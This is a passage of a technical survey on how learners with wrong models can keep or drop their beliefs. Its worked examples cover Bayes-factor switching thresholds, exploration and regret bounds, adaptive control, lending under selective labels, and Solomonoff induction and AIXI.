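An artist who believes their talent is 0 alternates between two levels of effort instead of settling on one. At an effort of 1, the artist sees sales of 4 and infers a demand of 4, which makes an effort of 2 look best. At an effort of 2, the artist sees sales of 6 and infers a demand of 3, which makes an effort of 1 look best. No single value of demand fits both results. The table extends the example to other beliefs, with noise of standard deviation 1 and any value of demand allowed.

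| Believed talent | Long-run effort | Inferred demand | Average payoff | Divergence per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in four periods out of five, otherwise 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 (true) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 or 1 | 1.33 or 1.6 | 2 or 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

At 0.2 per period, the artist who believes their talent is 0 passes a threshold of 20 after about 15 periods and a threshold of a million after about 69. A more stubborn artist takes longer to switch but still switches. The artist who believes their talent is 0.5 keeps the wrong model, but it does no harm because it leads to the right effort.

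Ba proves a more general version for problems in which effort yields more when outside conditions are better, and greater ability does not make effort yield more. Any degree of overconfidence can persist against rival models close to the learner's own, while underconfidence can persist only in separate ranges. Like the worker, overconfident people keep lowering both their effort and their opinion of conditions until they settle on a single level of effort. When underconfident people change their effort, the results lead them to move it back.

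The asymmetry depends on effort coming in steps. If the worker in the previous section believed their ability was 0 but could choose any effort, they would settle at about 3.79, where their model would fit exactly. Ba's *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025) shows that however small the steps are, the ranges in which underconfidence fails have a total length above some positive minimum. But the misfit shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the steps roughly quadruples the time an underconfident person needs to notice it.

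In a 2022 version of the paper, Ba applies the same theorem to investors and concludes that extreme pessimism about shares is more likely to last than extreme optimism. Optimists buy shares and gradually learn what the shares really earn, while pessimists stay out of the market and earn the safe return they expect.

Discovering the error gradually can take a very long time. Suppose shares return 6 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and an optimist is sure that the average is at least 10. Each year adds only (4/16)²/2, or about 0.03, to the logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of the truth, so the Bayes factor takes about 96 years to reach a threshold of 20. Pessimists could learn from published prices without buying anything, so their error would go undiscovered only if they ignored those prices.

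### Why entrenched beliefs survive

In another of Ba's examples, a person works at a single task and believes their success rate is 50 percent if they are lucky and 30 percent if they are not. The true rate is 50 percent, and the rival model allows only that rate. As results accumulate, the person rules out the 30 percent rate and comes to predict exactly what the rival does. But the Bayes factor also includes the early periods, when the person still gave the 30 percent rate some weight. If they initially gave the true rate a probability of 4 percent, the factor approaches 1/0.04 = 25 and passes a threshold of 20. If they gave it 10 percent, the factor never exceeds 10.

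Ba extends this calculation to agents who choose among actions. If a model can survive at some prior, it survives every rival at a given prior exactly when that prior puts a weight of at least 1/α on parameters that support a suitable self-confirming equilibrium. The minimum weight is 5 percent when the threshold α is 20, and 1 percent when it is 100. Ba concludes that someone who wants to change another person's view should propose the alternative early, before the belief becomes entrenched.

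The theorem requires that the model contain no trap that stops learning. Suppose a person can choose between two tasks, each of which actually succeeds half the time. Their model says that the first task succeeds 50 percent of the time with good luck and 30 percent with bad luck, and that the second succeeds 40 percent of the time either way. They start out considering good and bad luck equally likely, and they switch to the true model at a Bayes factor threshold of 1.1. If the first task succeeds, the Bayes factor rises to 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and they switch. If it fails, they conclude that they are probably unlucky and move to the second task, which reveals nothing about luck. They succeed at it more often than their model predicts, so they eventually switch too. Certainty of good luck would have been self-confirming, but a person who starts from even odds cannot hold on to that belief.

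A small wrong model can have an advantage over a larger correct one because it spreads its prior over fewer candidates. The version of Ba's paper published in 2026, *Robust Misspecified Models*, shows that simple wrong models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones. In Ba's example, a reader chooses among a left-wing, a neutral and a right-wing news outlet. The world is in a moderate state, where half of all stories favour the left. The left-wing outlet selects its stories so that 60 percent favour the left, and the right-wing outlet selects its stories so that 40 percent do.

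The reader's correct model allows for a left, a moderate and a right state, and for the outlets' bias. The wrong model allows only the two extreme states and underestimates the bias. It predicts that the left-wing outlet will report 60 percent if the left state is true, and that the right-wing outlet will report 40 percent if the right state is true. A reader with the wrong model prefers the outlet that matches their belief, so whichever extreme they come to believe in, their chosen outlet's reports match the model's prediction exactly. Both extreme beliefs are therefore self-confirming, and the wrong model can survive against any rival model, whatever the reader's prior.

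The correct model survives every rival only if the reader initially gives the moderate state a weight of at least 1/α. Below that weight, the reader may abandon the correct model for the wrong one and never return. In the online appendix, Ba proves that this becomes nearly certain when the reader starts out almost sure of an extreme state. With the recommended threshold of α = 20, this can happen only if the reader initially gave the moderate state less than a 5 percent chance, so the result applies to people who change their worldview on little evidence or once thought moderation very unlikely.

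### Nearby rivals, and too many

People often consider only small changes to their models. This protects a visibly wrong model very little, because one can build a better rival by moving each of the model's predictions slightly towards the truth. Under one such rival, the monopolist's sales follow the true line with a probability of 1 percent each period and otherwise follow the monopolist's own best line. The logarithm of the Bayes factor in this rival's favour still grows by about 0.19 per period, and at that rate the Bayes factor passes a threshold of 100 after about 25 periods rather than nine. Sales at the high price are so improbable under the monopolist's line that even a 1 percent chance of the true line makes them much more probable. Ba proves that a model that can survive all sufficiently close rivals at some prior can also survive all rivals at some prior.

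This changes if the agent questions only some of its assumptions. A monopolist that doubted its limits on the slope but not on the intercept would find no better model nearby, because its best-fitting slope of 10/3 lies well inside those limits. If it also doubted its upper limit of 40 on the intercept, it would find that raising the limit to 41 cuts the misfit on the same data from 0.52 to 0.13 per period. When rival models must come from such a restricted family, the agent can keep a model that doesn't fit exactly. This requires a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which no nearby member of the family predicts better, along with some technical conditions.

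Considering more rivals can also do harm. Ba constructs a case in which K outcomes are equally likely, one of them brings a loss, and the agent starts with the true model. The agent also considers K rivals, each of which makes a different outcome very likely. Whichever outcome occurs in the first period, one rival gave it nearly K − 1 times its true probability. With a threshold of 20 and 22 rivals, the agent therefore abandons the true model after a single observation. Every rival also exaggerates the chance of the loss when the agent doesn't pay for a small precaution, so the agent pays. All the models make the same predictions when it pays, so it never gets evidence that would lead it back to the true model.

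The more rival models an agent considers, the more likely one is to fit by luck. By Ville's inequality, the chance is at most K/α that any of K rivals ever looks more than α times as likely as the truth. An agent with more rivals therefore needs a higher threshold, and Ba shows that the earlier theorems still hold if the threshold is high enough for the number of rivals.

The result also depends on how the agent scores its models. If it compares only the best-fitting candidate in each, a larger model that contains the agent's own always fits at least as well. Ba proves that under this rule, when outcomes are continuous, no model, not even the true one, can survive every rival, whatever the threshold. The Bayes factor averages over the prior, which penalises the larger model for its extra candidates.

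### An agent that becomes more cautious

A central bank may suspect that all its models are wrong without having a better one to switch to. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that keeps its models but guards against errors in them, and becomes more cautious when they have explained the past badly. It values an action a by

Σ p(θ) × min over P of { E_P[u(a, y)] + (1/λ) × KL(P, Qθ(· | a)) }, summed over the candidates θ

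Here p(θ) is the agent's current belief in a candidate, u(a, y) is the payoff and E_P is the expected value when outcomes follow the distribution P. For each candidate, the agent imagines an opponent that replaces the predicted distribution with a worse one, P, but incurs a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two. The number λ measures the agent's concern that its model is wrong. When λ is close to zero, the penalty for departing from the model is so large that the agent just maximises its expected payoff. As λ grows, the agent comes closer to judging each action by its worst possible outcome.

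Suppose a candidate gives payoffs of 0 and 10 equal probability, so the expected payoff is 5. With λ at 0.1, the opponent lowers the probability of the 10 to 27 percent, which cuts the expected payoff to 2.7. Adding the opponent's penalty of 1.1 makes the action worth 3.8 to the agent. With λ at 1, the action is worth only 0.7.

The agent's long-run behaviour depends on how strictly it judges its models. If one of them is true, its behaviour converges to a self-confirming equilibrium. If none is true, Lanzani distinguishes the following types.

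| Type | How it treats unexplained evidence | Long-run behaviour when all its models are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Attributes too much of it to chance | Converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no doubts |
| Demanding | Treats early failures as if they were long-run failures | Converges to guarding against the worst distribution of outcomes that can actually occur |
| Statistically sophisticated | Weighs it as a likelihood-ratio test would | Keeps a moderate concern set by the fit of its best models, and may cycle |

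The demanding type can miss out on large gains because it would take a safe payoff of 0.45 over any gamble that might pay nothing, however often the gamble had succeeded. Lanzani proves that only the sophisticated type both guarantees itself the best safe payoff when its models are wrong and has no long-run regret when one of them is right.

The monopolist shows why the sophisticated type may cycle. With normal noise, the criterion reduces to expected revenue minus λ/2 times the variance of revenue. That variance is 4 at the low price and 100 at the high price. After a long time at the low price, the monopolist's line predicts revenue of 68 at the low price and 100 at the high price, so it stays only if λ, its concern, is above 2/3. But the line fits perfectly at the low price, so λ falls and the monopolist tries the high price again. Sales then fall far short of the prediction, so λ rises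 and the monopolist returns to the low price. Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy, where a cautious policy that the bank's models explain well leads to a more aggressive one that they explain badly.

Caution helps the monopolist. For example, if λ equals the average divergence per period, the monopolist charges the high price about once in 83 periods instead of once in 36, and its average loss falls from 1.33 to about 0.58.

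Doubting their model does not help the overconfident worker. The model explains every result at the effort they settle on, so their concern that it is wrong fades to zero. Even a permanent concern would not change their choice, because the noise in output is the same at every effort level and the criterion deducts the same amount from each.

### Selection by payoff

A wrong model might also disappear because the people who use it do badly. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020) studies a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions spread. They find that a model can resist a rival that fits the data better but leads to a worse action.

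For instance, suppose sellers can charge 2 or 3, and true mean sales are 7 and 3, so the better price is 2, with revenue of 14. Everyone believes that sales equal a constant minus twice the price. Most sellers are sure that the constant is at most 9. They underestimate sales at a price of 2, expecting 5, but still choose that price because they expect revenue of 10 there and 9 at a price of 3. A few newcomers think the constant could be as high as 12. From the others' sales of 7, they correctly infer that 11 fits best, which implies revenue of 14 at a price of 2 and 15 at a price of 3. They charge 3 and earn only 9, so their model dies out even though it fits the available data perfectly. An agent that compared how well the models fit, as Ba's does, could have switched to the newcomers' model.

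Ba reports that in the same framework a self-confirming equilibrium persists no matter how the learner enlarges the model. A learner who considers more possibilities can still explain the data with the old belief, and so has no reason to behave differently.

In games, a player with a wrong model can even earn more than one with the right model. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober study games in which people benefit from wrong conclusions because of how others respond to their resulting behaviour. Suppose two firms with no costs share a market in which the price is 12 minus their total output. If both know this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm wrongly believes that each unit lowers the price by only 0.5. It infers from the market price that the price at zero output must be 7.5, and produces 6. The other firm, which knows how output really affects the price, responds by cutting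 its output to 3. The price is 3, exactly as the mistaken firm predicts, and the mistaken firm earns 18. Checking its predictions or comparing its profits with those of better-informed firms would not lead it to correct its belief.

### Evidence that nobody examines

So far the agent has used all the data in its record. Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein instead consider people who pay attention only to data that their current model makes relevant to their decisions. According to Ba, such people realise their model is wrong if they notice something implausible, but what they notice also depends on the model.

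Suppose a baker is certain that the weather does not affect demand. The baker sells 80 loaves on wet days and 120 on dry ones, half of all days are wet, and each morning's forecast is accurate. Someone who recorded the weather alongside sales would see the pattern within a week or two. The baker has no reason to record it, so they treat the variation as noise and bake the same number of loaves every day. Unlike the settled worker, the baker could find the error without changing how much they bake, because the evidence appears every day regardless. An investor who thinks shares are worthless and skips the financial pages misses available evidence in the same way.

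## What exploration can and cannot reveal

The baker could find the error without changing anything, but the advertising firm at x = 2 has to change its advertising before its record contains any evidence of its error. Some learners could try every available action and still not find out which one is best.

A learner's current policy limits what it can discover. A shopkeeper who always charges 3 can learn how much sells at that price but nothing about demand at other prices. A different policy could reveal more. If the shopkeeper may charge anything from 2 to 4, trying these prices repeatedly would reveal demand at all of them, provided that none of them permanently drives customers away. But no policy available to the shopkeeper can distinguish two demand curves that differ only at prices above 4, so these curves are observationally equivalent.

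Not knowing demand at prices above 4 doesn't harm the shopkeeper, who can't charge those prices. The same holds for any agent that observes its own payoffs. If two environments produce the same distribution of observations at every available action, each action has the same expected payoff in both, so the same action is best. If the agent doesn't observe its payoffs, they could differ between the two environments, and so could the best action.

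### When the results never come back

Suppose a charity sends one of two medicines to a new patient each week and never learns whether it worked. In one environment, medicine A cures 70 percent of patients and medicine B cures 50 percent. In another, the rates are reversed. The charity's record contains only its own choices, so under any policy it sends A equally often, on average, in both environments. Compared with sending the better medicine, each dose of B loses an expected 0.2 cures in the first environment, and each dose of A loses the same in the second. Over n weeks, the expected losses in the two environments add up to 0.2n cures, so any policy loses at least 0.1n in one of them.

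Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partial-monitoring game. The learner knows how reward and feedback depend on its action and on a hidden outcome, but it sees only the feedback. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) showed that, apart from some degenerate cases, games with two possible outcomes fall into four classes according to how fast the learner's total shortfall must grow in the worst case. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) proves a corresponding result for a much wider family of games with finitely many actions. The table describes the classes by how much reward the learner must give up to get information, as *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) does.

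| Class | Price of the information the learner needs | Worst-case shortfall over n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | It needs none, because one action is always best | 0 |
| Easy | Small | About √n |
| Hard | Large | About n^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | It cannot get the information at any price | Proportional to n |

The charity's game is hopeless, but it would only be hard if the charity could telephone patients to find out whether they recovered. Suppose each call counts as a loss of 0.3 cures. After m calls, the charity's estimate of the difference between the medicines is typically off by about 1/√m, so it may choose the worse medicine and lose about that much in each of the n weeks. The total loss of 0.3m + n/√m is smallest when m grows in proportion to n^(2/3), and the loss then grows at the same rate. If patients wrote back unprompted, the game would be easy, because the charity would learn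 from every dose, and a medicine that is hard to distinguish from the better one is also nearly as good.

A game is hopeless unless the learner can work out, from the combined feedback of all its actions, the difference in reward between any two actions that might be best. The learner doesn't have to identify the whole environment. In one of Kirschner and colleagues' examples, the learner sees the same signal whatever happens, but the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0 under every outcome. The learner will never find out how likely the outcomes are, but it can choose the better action without knowing. The game would be hopeless if the learner also had to allow for parameters under which the second action gives the higher reward.

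Even a charity that hears from every patient may not learn whether two medicines cure the same people. Suppose A and B each cure half the patients. The same patients might recover on either one, or each medicine might cure exactly the patients the other fails. As long as each patient takes only one medicine, both possibilities produce the same records. The difference doesn't matter for choosing between A and B, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to develop a test to match patients to medicines.

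### A controller that cannot isolate its own effect

A record can leave a question open even when the learner's action changes all the time. Let s be the gap between a room's temperature and its target, and let u be an adjustment to the heating. The next gap is

s′ = a·s + b·u + noise

where a is the share of the gap that persists by itself and b is the effect of the heating. The controller knows neither number. It sets u = −k·s with k = 1, so s′ = (a − b)·s + noise. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, this gives s′ = 0.4·s + noise. If a is 1.4 and b is 1, it gives exactly the same.

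With the heating off, the gap would shrink by a tenth each period in the first system and grow by 40 percent in the second. Random weather keeps changing the temperature, but the heating changes in exact proportion to it, so no one can separate their effects using the record. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018) point out in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* that under a fixed rule of this kind, one can estimate only the combined coefficient, here a − bk.

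The mistake can persist and worsen performance. Suppose the cost in each period is s² + 0.3125u². The best k is then 1 for the first system and about 1.16 for the second. If the second system is the true one but the controller's model is the first, the controller keeps k at 1, its observations match the model's predictions, and its cost is about 3.7 percent higher than necessary.

The controller can separate the two systems by adding variation to u that does not depend on s. Suppose it tosses a coin each period and adds e, either +0.1 or −0.1, to the heating. Then s′ = 0.4·s + b·e + noise, and for given s and e, the mean of s′ differs between the two systems by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each period adds 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 to the divergence between the systems. The test described earlier, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, requires a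 divergence of at least 1.125 and therefore at least 900 periods. If e is ±0.5 instead, the minimum is 36 periods.

Changing the rule also distinguishes the two systems, because at k = 1.8 the combined coefficient is 0 in the first and −0.4 in the second. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) uses several randomly drawn rules for this purpose.

### How much variation is enough

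Engineers have a name for signals that vary enough to identify a system. In the heating example, s and u are *persistently exciting* if there are a window length N and a positive number ε such that, in every window of N periods,

Σ (w₁·s + w₂·u)² ≥ ε, summed over the window

for every pair of weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1. The condition means that no combination of the two signals ever stays close to zero for a whole window. Under u = −s it fails, because s + u is always zero. With the coin tosses s + u equals e, so its square is 0.01 in every period.

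*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) states the condition in continuous time and shows that a standard adaptive controller's estimates then converge to the true parameters. *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation* (2022) uses a weaker condition, in which informative windows must keep recurring but long uninformative stretches may separate them. If the random disturbances regularly come close to their known limits, the set of parameter values the controller has not ruled out still shrinks to the true values.

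In the first system, the coin tosses raise the average cost by about 0.7 times the variance of e, or 0.007 per period for tosses of ±0.1 and 0.18 for tosses of ±0.5. The controller needs proportionally more of the smaller tosses, at least 900 periods instead of 36, so the total added cost over the minimum number of periods is about 6.3 either way.

### Why the bill keeps growing

A single test has a fixed price, but a learner that goes on choosing forever has to go on paying. Suppose now that patients do report back to the charity, that A cures 60 percent and B 50 percent, and that the charity initially considers any pair of cure rates possible. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 how often such a learner must use the worse option. Their bound applies to every rule that does well in all environments, in the sense that its total shortfall always grows more slowly than any power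 of n. For large n, such a rule must use the worse option at least about

log n / KL

times on average. KL is the divergence between the option's true outcome distribution and the one that would make it exactly as good as the best option. Here that is the divergence of 0.6 from 0.5, or 0.020, so the charity must give B to about 49 × log n patients. By this formula, that is about 450 of the first 10,000 patients, at a cost of 45 cures, and about 680 of the first million.

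The logarithm comes from comparing the true environment with a rival in which A still cures 60 percent of patients but B cures 61. A good rule uses A for most patients in the true environment. Doing so in the rival would lose at least 0.01 expected cures per patient on at least half of the n patients, so the probability of this mistake can be hardly more than 1/n. The probability that the rule mostly uses A is therefore near one in the true environment and about 1/n in the rival. They can differ this much only if the divergence between the two environments' records is at least about log n. The environments differ only in B, so all of this divergence comes from patients who take B, each of whom adds about 0.02.

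The earlier test had a fixed error rate, so a fixed amount of evidence was enough. The charity's mistake does more harm the longer it lasts, so its permitted error rate must keep falling.

In 1997 Todd Graves and Lai extended the bound to problems in which one action can provide evidence about another. Their result turns on what researchers now call *confusing* environments. An environment is confusing if it belongs to the model class, gives the same outcome distribution as the truth at the truly best action, and has a different best action. A learner that simply repeated the best action could never rule such an environment out. It must therefore use other actions often enough to push the divergence from each confusing environment up to about log n. If it uses action a about c(a) × log n times, the lowest possible total shortfall is log n multiplied by the smallest value of

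Σ c(a) × (loss per use of a), such that Σ c(a) × KL( Q(· | a), Q′(· | a) ) ≥ 1 for every confusing Q′

Take the shop whose mean daily sales are 10 minus twice the price, with noise of standard deviation 1. It can charge 2.50, 3 or 3.50 and knows that demand is a straight line. The best price is 2.50, where it sells 5 on average and earns 12.50. A confusing line also gives sales of 5 at that price but falls by less than 5/3 per unit of price, so a higher price would earn more. The confusing line closest to the truth predicts sales of about 4.17 at a price of 3, where the true mean is 4. Each day at 3 adds 1/72 to the divergence and costs 0.50 in revenue, so the shop needs about 72 × log n such days, at a total cost of 36 × log n. A day at 3.50 adds four times as much to the divergence and costs four times as much revenue, so the total cost is the same. If the shop did not know that demand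 is a line, it would have to check each price separately, at a total cost of about 48 × log n.

This reason for continued exploration disappears when there are no confusing environments. McLennan's seller faces none, because the best price for either demand line keeps producing evidence about which line is true. If the seller avoids the uninformative price of 1 while it is unsure, its chance of still being wrong falls exponentially with the number of customers, and it can keep its expected total loss below a fixed limit however long it trades.

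The bound does not oblige anyone to explore, and an agent that discounts the future may be right to stop, as in the bandit.

### Invisible and harmless errors in control

The second system is a confusing environment for the heating controller when the first is true, because the two look identical under the first system's best rule but the second has a different best rule. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) analyse this situation for general linear systems in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*. They call a small change in the parameters invisible if it leaves the data under the optimal rule unchanged, and harmless if the rule the controller would derive from the changed parameters performs no worse, to a close approximation.

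If every invisible change is harmless, the controller needs only a short initial phase of random variation. After that, it can treat its latest estimate as exact, and its expected total shortfall over T periods grows no faster than the square of log T. If some invisible change is harmful, no method can keep the worst-case shortfall across nearby systems below the order of √T.

If heating is free, the heating controller's inability to separate a from b does not hurt its performance. The best rule is then k = a/b, which cancels each gap completely. Under this rule the controller can learn from the record only that a − bk is zero, but every pair that fits has the same ratio a/b and therefore the same best rule. Outside knowledge can make it possible to separate a from b. If the heater's manual listed b as 0.5, a combined coefficient a − bk of 0.4 at k = 1 would imply that a is 0.9. Faradonbeh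 and colleagues show that suitable information about the system reduces the shortfall from roughly √T to the order of log T.

The shop's total loss grows with log n and the controller's with √T because the shop has only three prices to choose from. Once it has ruled out the confusing lines, greater precision doesn't help it. The controller can set k to any value, so a better estimate always improves its rule a little. Suppose the controller adds random variation with variance 1/√t in period t. The loss from this variation over T periods is proportional to √T. The information collected by period t is proportional to √t, so the squared error in the rule is proportional to 1/√t, and the total loss from that error is also proportional to √T. Less variation would make the loss from error grow faster, and more would make the loss from the variation itself grow faster.

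### Four ways to schedule experiments

The simplest scheme is to run random trials at a fixed rate. Suppose a charity picks a medicine at random for one patient in ten and otherwise prescribes the one with the better record. It gives B to at least 500 of its first 10,000 patients, which is close to the Lai–Robbins figure. But it gives B to at least 50,000 of its first million patients, when 680 might have been enough. The advantage of a fixed rate is that the charity would soon notice if B improved.

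Trials can instead become rarer over time. Keskin and Zeevi trace this idea to Robbins, who in 1952 proposed scheduling certain periods for experiments. If the probability of a trial in period t is c/t, the number of trials over n periods grows like log n. Choosing c is difficult because the charity does not know in advance how much the medicines differ, and a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many trials to detect. If c is too small, the charity may prescribe the worse medicine for very long stretches.

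Under optimistic rules, the timing of exploration depends on the data. In a common version, the charity adds √(2 log t / N) to each medicine's observed cure rate, where t is the number of patients treated so far and N is the number who have taken that medicine, and prescribes the medicine with the higher total. While a medicine goes unused, its N stays fixed and log t grows, so its total slowly rises until the charity tries it again. If observed cure rates matched the true ones, this rule would give B to about 880 of the first 10,000 patients and 2,500 of the first million. Refined versions reduce this number to the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run.

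Thompson sampling does so too when each payoff is a success or a failure. It tries B less often as the posterior probability that B is better falls, and nobody has to choose a schedule. It also works for control. Faradonbeh and colleagues prove that drawing the system's parameters from a posterior, or adding suitable random errors to the estimates, keeps the shortfall close to √T.

Optimism and Thompson sampling both take only actions that would be best under some candidate. The charity that has to telephone its patients would never call under either rule, because sending the same medicine without calling is always cheaper. Kirschner and colleagues therefore use information-directed sampling, which picks the mix of actions with the lowest ratio of squared expected shortfall to information gained. This method can choose a call for the information it provides, and it achieves nearly the best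 possible growth rate in every class of game in the table.

### Exploring with a wrong model

All these schemes assume that the model class contains the truth. If it does, any mix that includes every action leads to the same answer. Otherwise, the best fit depends on the mix. For the monopolist, a better fit at one price means a worse fit at the other, and how often it charges each price determines which fit matters more.

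When the monopolist chooses its own prices, it charges the high price in one period out of 36 and expects the same revenue from either price. If someone makes it charge each price half the time, a formula from Esponda and Pouzo gives a best-fitting line with an intercept of 39 and a slope of 3.5.

| Price | Predicted sales | True mean sales | Predicted revenue | True mean revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
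| 2 | 32 | 34 | 64 | 68 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 20 |

The model is still wrong about both prices, but it now ranks them correctly. Its average fit is worse, with a divergence of 2 per period instead of 0.52. A learner that judged its experiments by how well the model fit afterwards would conclude they had failed.

If the monopolist then goes back to fitting all its data together, the correct ranking does not last. After 100 periods of experiment, 50 of them at the high price, it charges 2 and collects only low-price data. By about period 1,800, high-price periods make up only 1/36 of the data, the high price again looks better on the fitted line, and the alternation resumes. Permanent trials at a rate of 5 percent would prevent this, but they would cost 2.40 per period, compared with 1.33 for the alternation. A cheaper remedy is to estimate the line from the experimental periods alone, where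 both prices have equal weight.

Exploration can also make decisions worse. The overconfident worker, whose true return to effort is 3, settles on an estimate of 2.30. Esponda and Pouzo note that the bias shrinks as effort rises, so trials at low effort add the most misleading data. If an employer imposed zero effort in half the periods, the worker's estimate would fall to about 2.13. In the remaining periods, the worker would choose effort equal to this estimate and earn 7.12 on average, down from 7.26. If the employer imposed an effort of 6 instead, the estimate would rise to 2.56 and the worker's average payoff in the free periods to 7.40.

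Trials move the worker's estimate towards the return that the trials alone would imply, so trials at an effort below 2.30 do harm. But they also expose an error that was hidden while the model fitted every observation. At zero effort, the worker expects an output of 4.25 and gets 3. The worker would learn that the model is wrong by comparing predictions with results at each effort, but ends up worse off by only refitting it.

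Very rare trials can reveal the advertising firm's error but not the worker's. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines a refinement of Berk–Nash equilibrium that is robust to experimentation. It follows Reinhard Selten's idea of a trembling hand, in which the agent takes every action with a small probability that then shrinks towards zero. Even the smallest such probability matters for the firm, because many lines fit perfectly at x = 2 but only the true one also fits elsewhere. The worker at a given effort has a single best-fitting return, so as the trials become rarer, their weight in the estimate vanishes and the estimate goes back to 2.30.

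A learner that designs its own experiments will often choose ones that cannot expose its error. Suppose a shop is certain that demand is a straight line and can test any price from 1 to 5. It would estimate the slope most precisely by splitting its trials equally between 1 and 5, which halves the variance of the estimate compared with an even spread over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. But a straight line fits the average sales at any two prices perfectly, so these trials cannot show whether demand is curved. If the shop sells 8 a day at a price of 1 and nothing at 5, it concludes that daily sales are 10 minus twice the price. It then charges 2.50 and, suppose, sells 5 a day as expected. True sales at a price of 4 could still be 4 a day, where the line predicts 2, and the shop would be taking 12.50 a day when it could take 16. The even spread of trials would have shown this, but a shop that is sure of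 the line would reject it because it estimates the slope less precisely.

### Lenders who see only the loans they make

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that employers face it too, because they see job performance only for the people they hire. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses 390,644 applications that the online lender LendingClub received in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, none of them to the 180,903 applicants with a credit score below 660, so its loans from that year contain no direct evidence about how 46 percent of the applicants would have repaid.

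Refitting the model to new loans doesn't show how rejected applicants would have turned out. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a deployed model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone it accepts turns out as it predicts. Retraining on these cases pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed.

The Lai–Robbins argument applies directly because the best policy produces no data on a group that the lender rightly rejects. Suppose a lender breaks even if 80 percent of a group repay, and the true rate is 70 percent. An environment in which slightly more than 80 percent repay is then confusing. To satisfy the bound, the lender must approve about 36 × log n of the group's first n applicants, or about 330 of the first 10,000, even though it loses money on them.

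Few lenders have approved people at random and published the results. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 loans Monedo granted in the usual way, 39 percent went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66 percent of those loans went bad.

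Monedo historically accepted between 20 and 40 percent of applicants. If the random sample is representative, loans to between 73 and 84 percent of the people it normally turned away would have gone bad. Its scoring had therefore not been far wrong about them. A random trial can confirm a lender's belief as well as overturn it, and the lender cannot know which before paying for the trial.

The trials revealed more about how to judge a scoring model. One common measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. On the random sample this was about 80 percent, but estimates from normally accepted applicants alone were typically off by 12 percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues then tried a method that also uses the rejected applications. It repeatedly draws provisional outcomes for them, with probabilities based on earlier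 scores, and averages the results. This cut the typical error to about one percentage point. The method needs no random approvals, but without the random sample they could not have checked it against the real population.

Such a sample is expensive. For their profit calculations, Kozodoi and colleagues assume loans of $375 at 17.33 percent interest, and that the lender loses half of what is owed on each bad loan. With 66 percent of randomly approved loans going bad, the lender would lose an average of about $80 per loan, or roughly $158,000 on the whole sample. Random decisions do less harm where the usual decision is only slightly better than the alternatives. In the simulated debt collection of *JUBILEE* (2026), making 8 percent of decisions at random lowers the expected score by about half a percent.

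A lender can limit the cost of exploration by trying only applicants who narrowly miss the threshold. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds that lenders who never explore can end up with thresholds that are too high, and it proposes bounded exploration as a remedy. The bound also limits what the lender can learn. If LendingClub had tried only applicants with scores between 640 and 660, it would have learned how they repay but still depended on its model for everyone below 640.

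## Agents that consider every computable environment

The overconfident worker never learned the true return to effort because every candidate in their class was wrong. A learner might avoid this by leaving almost nothing out of its class. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every source of data a computer program could simulate, given unlimited time and memory. In the standard version, each source has a prior weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Simpler sources get more weight, but no source gets zero.

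This works for a learner that only watches. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a one-line proof of the guarantee. The predictor's probability for a record is a weighted sum over all the sources, so it is at least the true source's weight times the true source's probability. If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the record is never more than 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable under the true source as under the predictor, however long the record grows. If the source is a fixed sequence, such as the binary digits of π, this ratio at least doubles each time the predictor gives the actual next digit a probability of one half or less, so that can happen at most 100 times.

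### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to an agent that acts, called AIXI. Each period the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. It may therefore have a hidden memory, change over time or respond to an action years later. AIXI predicts with the mixture

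ξ(outcomes | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(outcomes | actions), summed over all computable environments ν

where w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. It follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under this mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a proposed measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, so nobody can run AIXI. Researchers use it to study what an agent with unlimited computing power could learn.

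### A prior that prevents every experiment
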